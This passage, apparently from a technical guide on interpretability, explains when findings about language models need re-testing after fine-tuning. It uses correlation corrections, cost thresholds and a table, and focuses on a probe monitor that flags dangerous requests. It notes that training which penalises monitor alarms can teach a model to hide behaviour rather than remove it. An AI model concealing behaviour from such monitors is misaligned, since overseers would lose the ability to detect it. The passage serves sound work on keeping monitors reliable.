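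A rough correction from survey statistics shows how large the effect can be. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. At a correlation of 0.2 it is 3.6, and if the models always agree, it is 1.

How much this matters depends on what the team wants to know. If the next model will be another fine-tuned version of the same base, the ten versions are directly relevant, because the new model will inherit the same mechanism. They are much weaker evidence about a model with a different base, because together they are close to a single case.

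To estimate how often fine-tuning changes a mechanism, it is better to count changes along the family tree than to count changed models. Suppose four of the ten versions have a changed mechanism, and all four descend from one intermediate model that already had the change. Fine-tuning changed the mechanism only once, so counting four changes would overestimate the rate. Storing the intermediate checkpoints makes it easy to check whether versions inherited a change.

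A stronger design tests a few descendants of each of several base models. If a finding holds in two descendants of each of five base models, it has survived ten fine-tuning runs from five starting points. Testing ten descendants of one base model could show only that the mechanism in that model is stable under fine-tuning.

### Choosing what to re-test

To decide where to begin, a team can consider the consequences of an error, the distance between the new version and the model the team tested, and the level of description.

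The damage an undetected failure would do matters most, because it can justify a re-test even when failure is unlikely. Suppose re-testing an internal monitor, such as a probe that flags dangerous requests, takes two days of work. If an undetected failure would do damage equivalent to 200 days of work, the re-test is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 per cent. The 30 successful re-tests can't rule that out, because they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The team would need about 300 successes with comparable findings before it could reasonably skip the monitor, so testing the monitor itself takes far less work. For a minor research finding that also takes two days to re-test, but whose failure would do only five days' damage, the threshold is 40 per cent, and the same 30 successes are enough to leave it alone for now.

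A finding is more likely to fail on a new model the further that model is from the one studied. A light fine-tune on unrelated data is a smaller risk than a long period of further pretraining. A new version trained from random weights inherits none of its predecessor's weights, so every finding about the predecessor is only a hypothesis about the new version until it is re-tested. Training that penalises a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm deserves special caution, because it rewards any change that prevents the alarm, including one that hides the behaviour without removing it.

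Detailed findings are likely to fail sooner than coarse ones. In the Pythia models, for example, individual attention heads lost their functions during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A claim about one head therefore needs re-testing sooner than a claim about the algorithm. A monitor that reads an exact direction in one layer is more like the claim about one head.

| Finding and new version | Cost of an error | Distance | Level | When to re-test |
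|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for dangerous requests, after long further training | High | Large | Detailed | Before release, with a full set of labelled examples |
| The same monitor, after a light fine-tune | High | Small | Detailed | Before release, starting with the hardest examples |
| Algorithm behind a behaviour that a safety argument relies on | High | Moderate | Coarse | Before anyone reuses the argument, by ablation |
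| Heads responsible for a minor behaviour | Low | Large | Detailed | When someone next needs the result |
| Presence of induction heads | Low | Any | Coarse | An occasional check |

The first test for the monitor is to run it unchanged on the same labelled requests in both versions, and compare how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. A monitor that catches 30 out of 30 dangerous requests could still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten, so a team that can tolerate only one miss in a hundred needs about 300 dangerous examples with no misses. The test requests should include some that the old version never handled well, because a new version may represent them differently from anything in the original test set.
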